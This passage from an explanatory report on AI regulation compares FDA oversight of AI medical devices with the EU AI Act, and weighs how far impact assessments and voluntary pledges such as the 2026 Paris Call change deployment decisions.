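The US has no equivalent general law, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Most of these devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new trial of patient outcomes. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

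After release, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that could cause one if they happened again. The limit is five working days when urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals also have reporting duties. A manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan that sets out how it will change its AI and test the changes. This makes it easier to correct a model without a new application each time.

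The US system is narrower than the AI Act because it concentrates on safety and effectiveness and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. It also has no general requirement to keep measuring every device's accuracy in use, although the FDA can order studies of particular devices. But it has been in operation for years, while most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. For AI in medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, and the EU's medical device laws cover injuries.

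Both systems depend on someone connecting an injury with a device. If software misses a growth during a colonoscopy and cancer appears three years later, the doctor may have no reason to suspect the software. Comparing detection rates between hospitals would be more likely to reveal the fault than waiting for reports.

### Do assessments and pledges change decisions?

The evidence on impact assessments comes mostly from individual cases. In Amsterdam, advice from welfare recipients changed some details of the model, but neither that advice nor the city's own assessments stopped the project before the pilot.

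*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public school system where reviews had more influence. One system estimated young children's body measurements from photographs to find those who might need a referral. The team built an early model within two months, but getting access to more schools took over six months longer. The system reached about a dozen schools, and wider use depended on better data and on having somewhere to refer the children.

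The other system analysed recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before any wider release, reviewers demanded limits on who could see the risk scores, a comparison with existing screening, and safeguards against stigmatising labels. They also required consent procedures, referral routes and a monitoring plan. Neither system went beyond a limited pilot.

These cases show that a review can restrict a system's use when reviewers have the authority to set conditions. They are weaker evidence that assessments prevent harm, since nobody measured what a full release would have done. Legara and colleagues built their framework from the same two projects, so the projects aren't an independent test of it.

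The EU's rights assessment gives outsiders less power than those reviewers had. Deployers must notify the authority of the results, but Article 27 does not require them to wait for its approval. Recital 96 says only that deployers "could involve" relevant stakeholders. A city could therefore complete the assessment, hear the same objections Amsterdam heard, and still deploy the system.

Voluntary pledges are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts may prove more useful than the testing promise, because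 a company can decide that outside testing is not appropriate for its next model, but one that learns of a fault in a rival's system has its own reasons to check for it.
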